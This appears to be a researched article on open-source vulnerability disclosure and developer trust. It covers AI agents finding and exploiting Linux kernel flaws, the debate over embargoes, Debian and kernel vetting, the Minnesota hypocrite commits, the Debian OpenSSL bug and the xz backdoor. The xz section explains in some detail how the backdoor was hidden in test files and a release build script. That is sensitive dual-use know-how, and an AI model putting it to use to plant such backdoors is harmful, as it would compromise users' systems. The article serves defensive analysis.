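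In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system of AI agents that search the kernel for flaws, check that each one is real, try to exploit it and write a patch. In one run, which cost $1.2 million, the agents validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary user become root. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. The agents initially identified 1,724 flaws, then narrowed them to those they could exploit, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which cites the news site Axios.

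That is almost seven times the 139 reports that linux-distros and its sister list had received by the end of October, and all of the flaws were in one program. Separate embargoes would be unworkable at that rate.

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that other people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws OpenAI found. This is the best available measure of how often searchers find the same flaw, and it partly supports the new rule. It falls well short of "systematically", since two thirds of the flaws were not under public discussion. But it can't include flaws that someone had found and kept quiet about, which are the ones that make an embargo dangerous.

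Fixing security bugs is now the bottleneck. Six weeks into Project Glasswing, an effort by Anthropic and its partners to find flaws with the company's Mythos model, the project had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects. More than 1,500 serious ones had been confirmed, of which almost 100 had patches, according to Risky Bulletin. Many of the rest were still private because their disclosure deadlines had not passed, so the gap may look worse than it was. AI-written patches help, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each one is right, and Fragnesia is an example of what happens when a fix is wrong.

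Canonical responded in September by speeding up Ubuntu's kernel updates, citing the growth in AI-driven CVEs (Canonical, *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy*). Each update now goes through a two-week cycle, and the cycles overlap so that a new kernel comes out every week. Customers who can't wait can take a kernel from a faster channel before Canonical has certified it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*). Two weeks is still longer than the seven days of secrecy that kernel developers usually allow, so an urgent fix probably has to use the faster channel or skip the schedule.

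### Whether a few days of secrecy still help

Between the public kernel fix and the distributions' updates, users' safety depends on attackers not noticing what the patch is for.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argued in August 2026 that attackers now notice security patches almost at once. After developers shared one for discussion, his website began receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his estimate that this took about ten minutes instead of the usual few days. Using his own AI agents and only a rough idea of the bug, Madhavapeddy could find the exploit well before the public patch was available, according to the extract in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*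 (2026) reported his conclusion that open-source projects must fix and release much faster.

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they sound. Automated scanners send suspicious requests to websites all day, some of them testing for this kind of flaw, and a few requests don't show that an attack succeeded. The experiment with the agents is more convincing, although Madhavapeddy knew that a bug existed and roughly where. Its result is bad news for the kernel, whose developers hide security fixes among thousands of ordinary patches. That works only while reading them all is too much trouble, and agents that can find and exploit an unknown flaw for about $1,280 can probably check a patch for much less.

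Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation had drawn a similar conclusion on oss-security in April. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a language model had helped to find, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that asking a model for help with a secret flaw might reveal it. Greg Dahlman thought this risk was small because, even if AI companies train on users' conversations, training a large model takes much longer than the 14-day embargo that the lists allow (Dahlman, 2026).

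Dahlman argued that AI had made finding flaws much easier without making repairs equally fast, and that shortening or abolishing embargoes would not close the gap. iTnews reported that Kroah-Hartman agreed and added that different groups often reported the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. That supports Tarreau's rule for the period before a fix exists, when secrecy slows the repair, but it is weaker support for applying the rule in the days afterwards, when distributions need time to build and test.

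An accident in October 2026 gave some idea of what happens without those days. On 20 and 21 October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to developers, sent six reports to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers. Five concerned the kernel and one a separate network manager. Kroah-Hartman replied to the kernel reports, asking why they had gone to a public list. One of them included a working exploit that gave root access, for a flaw that had no merged fix or CVE number. The flaw was in the path that the Dirty Frag fix had missed.

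Nobody had reported an attack using any of the six flaws by 24 October, when the security company Sysdig published its analysis, according to *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026). This is weak evidence against the idea that attackers strike within minutes, because the published exploit is useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine, and victims often discover such intrusions late. Publication also let administrators defend their systems before any patch arrived. Sysdig could advise those who didn't need the kernel's file-sharing server to unload it, since it contained the two highest-rated flaws.

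The accident still left AlmaLinux without fixes ready for production. By 23 October its developers, who had released Dirty Frag fixes within a day, had patched kernels only in testing. With a week's private notice they would probably have finished. But waiting that week might not have been safe for the flaw with the exploit. The kernel's developers had received a report of the same flaw from somebody else the week before, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026), so at least one finder besides the Zero Day Initiative already knew about it.

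One of the two highest-rated flaws already had a patch, in a branch of code meant for Linux 7.5. Since 7.4 was still in testing at the end of November, users would have waited until 2027 for 7.5. Phoronix, which Slashdot quoted, expected the developers to speed up the patch now that the flaw was public. The kernel's rules allow secrecy only for testing or distributing a patch, and nobody had been using it for that.

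Long embargoes for flaws found with AI are harder still to justify. The security firm Wiz found a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, on 19 August 2026, using its own tool with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported its findings to PHP's security team on 24 August. According to the timeline that Willison reproduced, the team acknowledged them on 21 September and planned to release fixes on 21 October. Under that plan, the flaw would stay secret for 58 days after the report, nearly half of which passed before the team replied.

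## How Debian and the Linux kernel decide whom to trust with changes

Whether developers prepare a fix in secret or in public, someone with authority over the code has to accept it before it reaches users. That person could also slip in a backdoor, or make a mistake that nobody else notices. Debian's members guard against this mainly by vetting applicants, who go through months of checks and can then change any package in the distribution without asking anyone. The kernel has no admission process. Its developers instead examine patches, and they trust a contributor more as more of that person's patches turn out well.

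### Joining Debian

People can contribute to Debian for years without joining. Someone who packages a program hands it to a sponsor, an existing member who checks the package and uploads it for them. Anyone who wants to upload alone should first have maintained packages for at least six months, according to Debian's guide for new members. They then go through the steps in Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*:

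1. The applicant registers on a website. An advocate, a member who has worked with them, sends a signed email about their background, their work for Debian and their plans.
2. A team called Front Desk looks at that work and assigns an application manager, another member who runs the checks.
3. The application manager checks the applicant's identity. The applicant needs a cryptographic key that at least two members have signed.
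4. The applicant explains their own view of free software and shows that they can apply Debian's procedures to concrete situations.
5. The applicant submits samples of their work and answers questions about it.
6. The application manager writes a report, and Front Desk checks it for formal problems.
7. The Debian account managers, a small group that controls membership, decide. Sometimes they phone the applicant first. If they approve, they create an account and add the key to Debian's keyring.

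The key has a private half, which its owner uses to sign files, and a public half, which anyone can use to check the signatures. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved a file, but not who the holder is. Developers therefore sign each other's keys, traditionally after meeting in person, and call the resulting network the "web of trust". Debian's servers accept a package if its signature matches a key in the keyring. Debian's *README* for the keyring says, "Anyone who has a key in here is an uploading Debian Developer."

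Under Debian's *Key consistency checks*, members should be able to link every key to a real-world identity, but Debian Wiki's *Identification of the Applicant*, last updated in 2020, also allows pseudonyms or anonymity "in certain circumstances". When the pandemic stopped people from meeting, the account managers and Front Desk also began accepting endorsements. As Zini and Bécue announced for them in November 2020, a member can now endorse a key by describing work they did with the person who used it. Enough endorsements can replace key signatures, though older endorsements count for less.

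Zini and Bécue were clear that an endorsement connects a key with a reputation for work, not an identity. Debian can therefore admit someone no member has met. For everyday purposes, reputation may be the more useful evidence, since users mainly need to know that a package comes from the person who did the earlier good work. A verified name matters more when something goes wrong, because a traceable person has more to lose.

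Admission is slow. In mid-November 2026, Debian's *Statistics* showed 12 open applications for full membership, the oldest of which dated from July 2025.

### Limited rights, inactive members and removal

Debian created a more limited role, Debian Maintainer, in August 2007, according to Debian's *How You Can Join*. Debian Maintainers need only one signature on their key and can upload certain packages on their own once a full member has given them permission for each package. They cannot vote. According to the Debian Wiki, most people are expected to spend six months in this role before applying for full membership.

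| Status | What they can upload | Vote | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Packages that a sponsor has checked | No | Not known |
| Debian Maintainer | Packages they have permission for | No | 244 |
| Developer, non-uploading | Same as a Debian Maintainer | Yes | 43 |
| Developer, uploading | Any package | Yes | About 990 |
| Emeritus (retired developer) | Packages that a sponsor has checked | No | Not known |

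The quorum that Debian (2026) published for a vote in August implies 1,045 full members, six more than in April. Giraud announced that seven more people joined in September and October, and that eight became Debian Maintainers.

Roughly a thousand people, including some who stopped contributing years ago, can therefore each change any package. An abandoned key is a particular risk because its owner may not notice if someone steals it. Andreas Tille, then the project leader, warned in *Bits from the Debian Project Leader February 4* (2026) that some accounts important to security had no active oversight. He thought politeness was part of the cause. Volunteers don't like to ask a friend whether they are still active, and people who drift away rarely say so.

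Debian's team for missing members discussed a timetable for handling inactive members at the 2025 conference. A member who had been inactive for six months would get an automated email every month for another six. If they never answered, someone on the team would write to them personally. After a further month of silence, the team would put their packages up for adoption and ask on the members' private mailing list whether anyone could reach them. Only then would the team refer the case to the account managers. Even under these stricter rules, an unused key would stay valid for at least 13 months. Tille had seen "no visible progress" towards adopting them. In November 2026, four removal cases were open, all begun in mid-May, and two other members had asked to retire.

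The account managers can also expel a member for misconduct, and the keyring's maintainers then delete that member's key. The Debian Wiki's *Debian Account Manager (DAM) resources* links to the procedures, including a 2019 one for appeals. In 2019, after a developer they had removed over his conduct acknowledged his mistakes, the account managers reinstated him and reduced the penalty to a six-month warning.

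Nobody regularly reviews the account managers themselves. Former Debian project leader Jonathan Carter appointed five of them with no end date. Stefano Zacchiroli, another former leader, proposed that all such appointments expire automatically. At present, a leader who wants to replace someone has to dismiss them, which Zacchiroli called "highly confrontational". Tille reported the idea approvingly and noted that a leader could adopt it without changing the constitution.

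### How kernel developers build trust

Newcomers to the kernel start by emailing patches. If these are consistently good, a maintainer may ask them to review other people's work. Eventually somebody proposes adding them to MAINTAINERS, a text file in the kernel's source code. This proposal is itself a patch and goes through the usual review.

Each entry in the MAINTAINERS file covers one part of the kernel. It lists the files, the people responsible, the mailing list and a status such as "Supported" or "Orphan". A script uses these entries to show patch authors whom to write to. An entry makes someone responsible for a part of the kernel but doesn't by itself let them change the official version. A maintainer has influence only as long as the people above them keep merging the changes they send.

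Anyone who passes on a patch adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit it. The lines record who handled each change. When maintainers ask Torvalds to merge a set of patches, they normally sign the request with a cryptographic key so he can check that it came from them. This practice became more important after intruders broke into the kernel's servers in 2011. According to the kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, the people who run those servers now assume that any part of them could be compromised at any time, and they ask developers to trust each other's signatures and never the server a file came from.

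Kernel developers also have a web of trust, but a signature gives them less authority than it does in Debian, where it is enough to publish a package. A kernel maintainer's signature proves who sent the patches, and Torvalds can still refuse them. Maintainers can also stop trusting someone without any procedure, by reading that person's patches more sceptically or ignoring them. This is quicker than expelling a Debian developer, but the person has nobody to appeal to.

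### The University of Minnesota patches

In August 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether kernel maintainers would accept deliberate flaws. Each of their patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", would fix a small, real problem while creating a worse one. For example, a patch might release memory that a program had failed to release, but while other code was still using it.

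The researchers sent five patches from two invented identities, according to an article on the news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers made a mistake and the patch was correct. The other three had real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had spotted the bug.

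The researchers published a paper on the experiment in November 2020. In April 2021, a student at the university sent more patches of doubtful value. Greg Kroah-Hartman concluded that the experiment had resumed, asked maintainers to refuse everything from the university and began removing its earlier contributions. The next day the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers elected by their peers, said that the new patches appeared to have been sent in good faith. The Foundation and the board then asked the researchers to give a full account and withdraw the paper. The researchers apologised and withdrew it.

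The board still had to check everything that people at the university had contributed over the years. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* puts the total at 435 commits, that is, changes already in the kernel. The board sorted them as follows:

| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
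| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reported that over 80 developers helped with the review and repairs, and that Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches. The board found that developers had caught or ignored every incorrect patch from the experiment. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* took this to mean that the review process works.

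Three bad patches are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since maintainers rejected some of them for unrelated reasons. The 435 commits are a better test, and less reassuring. Maintainers had accepted at least 64 of them, about 15%, despite faults, apparently all from people who meant well. Most of these were probably harmless, since an incorrect fix doesn't always open a security hole. But someone who wanted to plant a hole could make it look like an honest mistake.

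The ban also shows how badly people judge intent. Kroah-Hartman knew the student's name, university and previous work, and still seems to have mistaken poor patches for malicious ones. The board had trouble even identifying contributors, because it searched for their patches by email address. After the board's report came out, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that the board had missed a visiting student who had sent four patches from a Gmail account.

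According to LWN's summary, *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board's recommendations included an internal review of patches before submission and a guide to good practice for researchers. Kernel developers published the guide in 2022. It allows researchers to study the public record freely but requires a developer's explicit agreement before they experiment on that developer.

### Debian's broken random numbers

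The person who made the worst mistake in Debian's history had every qualification that its admission process tests. In April 2006 a user reported that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, gave warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). The code was reading memory before anything had been written to it. OpenSSL's developers knew this and considered it harmless, because whatever was in that memory might make the numbers slightly less predictable.

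The Debian developer responsible for the package traced the warnings to two lines. One mixed in the leftover memory, which the generator did not need. The other looked almost identical but added the real randomness that the generator had collected from the operating system. The developer asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both lines, received an encouraging reply, and removed them in September 2006.

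After that, the only thing that varied was the process ID, a number the operating system gives to each running program. A Debian machine could therefore generate only 32,767 different SSH keys of any given type and size, according to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008). People use SSH keys to log in to remote machines, and an attacker could now generate the whole set in advance and try each one.

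The keys looked and worked normally, so almost two years passed before Luciano Bello, another Debian developer, found the flaw. Weimer (2008) announced it on 13 May 2008 in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* and marked it as specific to Debian. The original OpenSSL did not have the flaw, but Ubuntu and other distributions based on Debian had inherited the change.

Even after the update, every key made on an affected machine stayed weak until its owner replaced it. Attackers were still exploiting such keys 16 years later, according to *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a first-person account of finding the flaw nearly a year before Bello did and never reporting it.

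Russ Cox thought it pointless to ask who had made the mistake, since everyone makes them, and more useful to ask why nobody noticed. Part of the reason is that Debian relies heavily on vetting developers when it admits them. An advocate vouches that someone deserves "unsupervised, unrestricted upload rights", in the words of Zini and Bécue's sample message, and once that person is admitted, nobody else has to read what they upload. A kernel developer would have had to post the same change for a maintainer to accept. That might not have caught the mistake, because the Debian developer did ask people who knew the code, and a reviewer would still have had to notice that the two lines did different jobs.

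Debian does require a specialist team to approve packages that are new to the archive, which wait in a queue until then. For a long time only a few people did this work, and in early 2026 Tille handed it to a new team over the objections of some of those involved. The new team couldn't start properly at first because it had no access to the queue. This review wouldn't have caught the OpenSSL change, because the change arrived as an update to an existing package.

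### The removal of Russian maintainers

Kernel maintainers can also lose their position for reasons unrelated to their work. On 18 October 2024 Kroah-Hartman published a patch that deleted names from MAINTAINERS. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said those removed could return if they supplied "sufficient documentation". All of them appeared to be Russian, and most used Russian email addresses. Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024) reposted a report that counts about a dozen, while The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* gives the figure as 11, from the Russian news site OpenNET. Torvalds backed the decision on 23 October.

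The 11 maintainers were removed because of American sanctions on Russia, which bind the Linux Foundation. Nobody had accused them of sending bad patches. Another maintainer, James Bottomley, summarised the lawyers' advice on the mailing list, saying that people could not be in MAINTAINERS if their employer was on the American sanctions list or owned by a company that was.

Kernel developers could not have voted to exempt an American organisation from sanctions, and neither could Debian's developers, even though they can overrule their account managers. But kernel developers could have had a clear explanation and some notice. Two months later geert (2024), in the LWN comment *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*, was still asking for a public statement from the Foundation's lawyers, written rules for such cases and an apology to those removed. The commenter understood that the organisers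 had already presented the reasons at the invitation-only Maintainers Summit in Vienna, about a month before the patch. People who weren't there, probably including some of the 11, learned of the policy from a one-line note.

Kroah-Hartman could easily make this removal without breaking a rule, because there was no rule on how someone kept a place in the file. The same informality makes it easy for kernel developers to extend trust.

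### What the checks can establish

Debian's admission process gives fairly good evidence that the same person has been behind a key for months, and that this person can build packages and follow the rules. The kernel's maintainers get similar evidence from a contributor's patches. Neither group learns much about what the person intends to do once they have more access. A patient attacker can do good work until people trust them, as the person using the name "Jia Tan" did for two years before planting the xz backdoor. Even an honest developer may later come under pressure from an employer or government, or have their key stolen, and Debian's members check each other thoroughly only once.

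The Linux Foundation has been trying to improve how developers prove who they are. In October 2024 its head, Jim Zemlin, asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people known to other developers, without a central database of everyone's details. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes the resulting system, in which developers would hold digital credentials confirming their relationships and memberships. Someone trusted in the kernel project could then show this to another project. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, presented the idea to kernel developers in Prague on 7 October 2026. They were concerned about the xz backdoor and about North Korean workers who get jobs under false names.

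The kernel's maintainers were due to review the system the next day. When kernellogger posted the plan on social media, someone asked whether this was just the web of trust, "like a 30 year old thing". It is close to that, though the new credentials would reveal less about people and would work across projects. They could make it harder to use an invented identity, as the Minnesota researchers did, if maintainers asked strangers for credentials before reading their patches. They wouldn't have prevented Debian's OpenSSL error, because everybody knew who the developer was.

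Evidence of skill may be getting weaker. In August 2026, 425 Debian developers voted on whether contributors may use generative AI. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor forbids it. Contributors must understand, review and test the work they submit, and are responsible for it. The text encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. They must not give embargoed security information to an outside AI service without explicit permission.

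Debian's developers rejected a proposal to ban AI-written contributions, with 144 voters preferring it to no decision and 257 preferring no decision. Its supporters argued that newcomers who depend on language models don't learn how Debian's packaging works, and so can't replace experienced developers who leave. This matters for admissions because an applicant could now have a model prepare the sample packages and draft answers to the application manager's questions. The advocate has worked with the applicant for months and is better placed than the application manager to notice this.

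## The xz backdoor and how distributions responded

The person or group behind the name Jia Tan never had to pass Debian's admission checks, because they became a maintainer upstream, in the xz project itself. Distributions accepted Jia Tan's releases of the compression tool as they had always accepted the project's releases. xz had long depended on one volunteer, Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008. Developers use xz to compress software packages and kernel images, and many programs load its library, liblzma, to read compressed data.

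### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a harmless settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they look sound even in hindsight. Collin first merged one of Jia Tan's patches in February 2022.

In April an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that a patch of Jia Tan's was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four. In May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. On 7 June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest but long-term mental health problems had limited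 what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. The two accounts sent three more such messages that month. In one, Ens sympathised with Collin's illness and suggested that he hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. The attacker probably invented Kumar and Ens.

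Jia Tan's rights then grew in steps:

- In October 2022 Collin added Jia Tan to the project's organisation on GitHub, the site that hosted its code.
- In November he redirected the address for bug reports to both of them.
- By the end of December Jia Tan could merge changes directly.
- In March 2023 Jia Tan built and published a release, 5.4.2, for the first time. Collin had built his last one in January.
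- In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, where they controlled it.

Collin writes on the project's website that he never gave Jia Tan access to his own server, which held another copy of the code (Collin, 2024).

Collin decided alone whether to trust a new maintainer with xz, and he was the person who most needed the help. The people who vet Debian's applicants aren't looking for someone to take over their own work. Exhausted maintainers are a security risk because they need help from the people they are vetting, and because tired people miss things.

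In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, LWN editor Jonathan Corbet (2024) doubts that exhaustion is the whole explanation. He points out that paid and rested maintainers welcome outside help too, so a patient attacker could win trust in many projects. One of the patches supports his view. In June 2023 another unknown account, Hans Jansen, proposed choosing a fast checksum routine when the library starts. Collin reworked the change, and eight months later the backdoor used it as its entry point. Since the change also made sense as an optimisation, a reviewer with plenty of time would probably have accepted it.

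### Why reviewers missed it

Jia Tan split the backdoor between xz's public repository and its release archive. On 23 February 2024 they added files to the samples in the repository that developers use to test whether xz handles good and damaged data correctly. Two of these files contained most of the malicious code in disguised form. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, and its release archive included a build script with an extra line that wasn't in the repository. When someone built the package, that line started a chain of commands that extracted the code from the test files and put it into liblzma.

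Reviewers who read only the repository saw two unreadable test files, which was normal. A note written long before Jia Tan arrived explained that there was no better source code for many such files than the files themselves. Reviewers who compared the release archive with the repository would have found an extra script, but also many harmless ones, because developers usually generate build scripts while preparing a release. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) calls checking all these differences across a distribution hard and boring, and would prefer people to spend that time on the actual source code.

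A simpler check might have raised questions, because no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files. But it was nobody's job to make sure that every test file was used.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but packagers at Debian and several other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, which starts a Linux machine's services. Their modification loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded xz's library, liblzma. Each dependency had a reasonable purpose, but the people responsible for one had little reason to examine the others.

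The build script added the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (Fedora uses RPM) for ordinary 64-bit PCs, so a developer who compiled xz by hand got a clean copy. On an infected server, the attacker could run commands without logging in by hiding them in the start of an SSH connection.

### Five weeks in circulation

Debian's packagers added 5.6.0 to unstable, their development branch, on 26 February. It reached testing, the branch that becomes the next stable release, on 5 March. Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Fedora packager, to get the new version into Fedora 40.

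On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, which would apparently have cut the backdoor's route to OpenSSH. Systemd's maintainers merged the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attacker hurry. Meanwhile, the memory checker valgrind had started reporting errors in liblzma on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March. The next day they replaced the two test files and released 5.6.1, saying that the new files came from a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce them.

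On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Other unknown addresses supported the request, and Debian updated two days later.

### Discovery and response

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian unstable machines were using a lot of processor time. Failed login attempts took 0.81 seconds, up from 0.30. He had also seen valgrind errors. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he traced the delay to liblzma and at first assumed someone had tampered with Debian's package. He therefore wrote to Debian's security team, and later to the private list for distributions.

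Freund didn't report the backdoor to xz's developers first because he had concluded that whoever committed the code was probably involved. A report to xz's usual address would have gone to Jia Tan.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | Freund alerts Debian and the distributors' list. Red Hat assigns the number CVE-2024-3094. Debian goes back to an older version, and Arch Linux rebuilds 5.6.1 from the repository instead of the archive |
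| 29 March, 15:51 | Freund dates his public warning to oss-security |
| 29 March, 16:17 | Alex Gaynor, a subscriber, asks whether going back to a version before 5.6.0 is enough |
| 29 March | Debian issues its advisory almost immediately. Red Hat announces that Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta contained the backdoor |
| 30 March | Debian stops building packages and starts rebuilding its build machines from the stable release. Collin removes Jia Tan from the project's email address |
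| 30 March, by 11:00 | GitHub has disabled the xz repository |
| 2 April | GitHub restores Collin's account |
| 9 April | The code is available on GitHub again |
| 29 May | Collin publishes a review of the project's code and clean releases |

Debian went back to the older 5.4.5 code but numbered the package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1, because update tools install whichever version has the higher number. Going back to 5.4.5 was somewhat risky, since Collin had built no release after 5.4.1 and 5.4.5 was therefore also Jia Tan's work. Collin still lists only 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 as backdoored.

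Freund's warning became public a day after he told the distributors, and the security researcher Tavis Ormandy asked why they had kept a backdoor secret. Solar Designer admitted that the list had no clear policy on this. Some members had wanted to publish at once, and he had suggested one day as a compromise. He didn't want to disrupt the plans of CERT/CC and CISA, two American bodies that coordinate responses to such threats, and he had privately worried about how the attackers would react once they learned how much people knew. Distributions used the day to prepare older versions and advisories, so users had something to install when the news came out. Ormandy (2024) would still have argued for immediate public discussion. In another exchange on the list, one participant raised the risk that organisations would be compromised during an embargo, and another the risk that they would be attacked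 before a remedy existed.

The attacker already knew about the backdoor, so an embargo could only hide it from others. Hiding it turned out to matter little, because the backdoor worked only for someone with the attacker's key. But the distributors couldn't have known this on 28 March, since even Freund's public message left open what the hidden code checked. A one-day embargo seems defensible, but a normal week-long one would have left administrators running a backdoor that the attacker could use at any moment, when they could have gone back to an older version themselves.

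GitHub's response did more harm. Its staff suspended both Jia Tan and Collin and disabled the repository, which broke the links in Freund's message. Alexander Patrakov had to repost them with mirror addresses. Corbet wrote that blocking the repository hindered people analysing the attack and protected nobody. Suspending Collin is easier to defend, because nobody outside could yet be sure he wasn't an accomplice. He continued the project from his own server, which neither Jia Tan nor GitHub controlled.

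Collin also decided to keep the malicious files in the repository's history. Removing the eight commits would have stopped antivirus programs from flagging them, but the files are harmless without the script, which was never in the repository.

The safeguards around xz performed very unevenly.

| Safeguard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on releases | Failed | Jia Tan's signatures were genuine |
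| Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds programs strange input to find bugs | Failed | Jia Tan had arranged to receive its reports, and had switched off the feature the backdoor later used |
| Packagers' choice of when to update | Failed | Debian adopted 5.6.0 within two days |
| Valgrind | Worked late | It reported real errors, which Jia Tan explained away, but they also made Freund suspicious |
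| Separate testing and stable releases | Worked | The backdoor reached mostly pre-release versions, plus openSUSE's continuously updated Tumbleweed |
| Private notice to distributions | Worked | Updates were ready when the news came out |
| Freund's slow logins | Luck | The backdoor's search through memory took half a second, and a faster one might have escaped his notice |

### Backdoored images on Docker Hub

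Debian replaced the package, but copies remained on Docker Hub, a site for container images, which bundle a program with the parts of an operating system it needs. In August 2025, the security firm Binarly found 12 official Debian images that still contained the backdoor (*Persistent Risk*, 2025). Most had tags dated 11 March 2024. Binarly also found 24 listings for images that other people had built on these. Four of the listings had a `latest` tag, so users who wanted the newest version would have got the backdoor.

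Binarly checked only a small part of Docker Hub, which has nearly 12 million repositories. Docker offers no way to look up which images derive from a given one, so Binarly compiled a list of likely candidates by hand and with Google. It looked only at Debian-based images, because Docker Hub keeps old Debian images, and did not search beyond images built directly on the infected ones.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the images. A member of Debian's cloud team replied that the team didn't maintain them and pointed to the people who did. Tianon Gravi, one of those maintainers, decided to leave them up. According to It's FOSS, he argued that there were few ways to attack anyone through them and that they were extremely old. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* quotes a description of them as "historical artifacts".

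Binarly partly agreed, since an attacker would need the key and network access to a container running an SSH server, and few containers run one. But the firm, which sells tools for finding such files, thought leaving a backdoor publicly available was too risky. Gravi's argument holds for the dated Debian images, because someone has to request a 2024 snapshot by name. It is weaker for the images built on them, whose users may never learn which Debian snapshot is underneath. Deleting the original images wouldn't have fixed the ones built on them, but a warning on the originals might have reached the people who maintain those later images.

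Docker's staff responded faster to a more direct threat. Attackers published compromised images of the security scanner Trivy between 19 and 23 March 2026, and anyone who ran one might have exposed their passwords and access keys. Docker and Trivy's maker removed the images around 08:00 on 23 March, according to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

### Making packages match their source

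Debian developers traditionally assemble a source package on their own computer, sign it and upload it. Someone reading the package's public repository can't be sure the uploaded package contains the same files.

Sean Whitton and Ian Jackson designed the tag2upload service to close this gap. A developer signs a tag, a label fixed to one state of the repository, and pushes it to Debian's server. As Whitton describes it, the service checks the signature against Debian's keyring, makes a source package from that state and uploads it to the archive under its own signature.

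They had a working prototype in 2019, but the team that runs the archive refused to accept its uploads. In 2024 Whitton proposed a general resolution to overrule that team, and six developers seconded it, according to a copy of Debian's vote page. He later withdrew the proposal. The service launched in February 2026 (Whitton, 2026). It has since left its test phase, and about 95% of uploads succeed. Most failures come from package inconsistencies that older methods don't detect, according to LWN's *Debian's tag2upload considered stable* (2026). The service is optional, and the Debian wiki lists uploads to the queue for new packages among the cases it doesn't support.

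This would not have stopped the xz backdoor. Debian's packagers had imported the malicious archive into their own public repository, and Freund's message linked to the altered line there. A signed tag would have covered the malicious code too.

In January 2026 Lucas Nussbaum described another service, debaudit, which compares Debian's source packages with their repositories and with the archives that upstream developers publish. It would probably have missed the backdoor too, because Debian's copy came from the archive that Jia Tan had published. Participants then discussed whether to keep a package out of testing if it starts failing these checks, and one warned against blocking too much outright.

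To catch a script like Jia Tan's, someone has to compare upstream's archive with its repository. Josefsson describes two ways to make this practical. Distributions could stop building from archives that differ from the repository, as Arch did for xz on 28 March and the operating system Haiku did two days later. Or upstream developers could publish a recipe for generating the archive from the repository, so that outsiders can regenerate it and compare. Python's package index addresses part of the same problem with signed statements of where a file was built.

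### Reproducible builds

A clean source package can still produce a malicious program if someone has tampered with the machine that builds it. After the discovery, Debian's developers apparently feared that the backdoored xz had reached their build machines, which would explain why they stopped work and rebuilt them. Reproducible builds provide another check. If independent people build the same source in the same environment and get bit-for-bit identical files, an attacker would have to compromise all their machines to hide a change.

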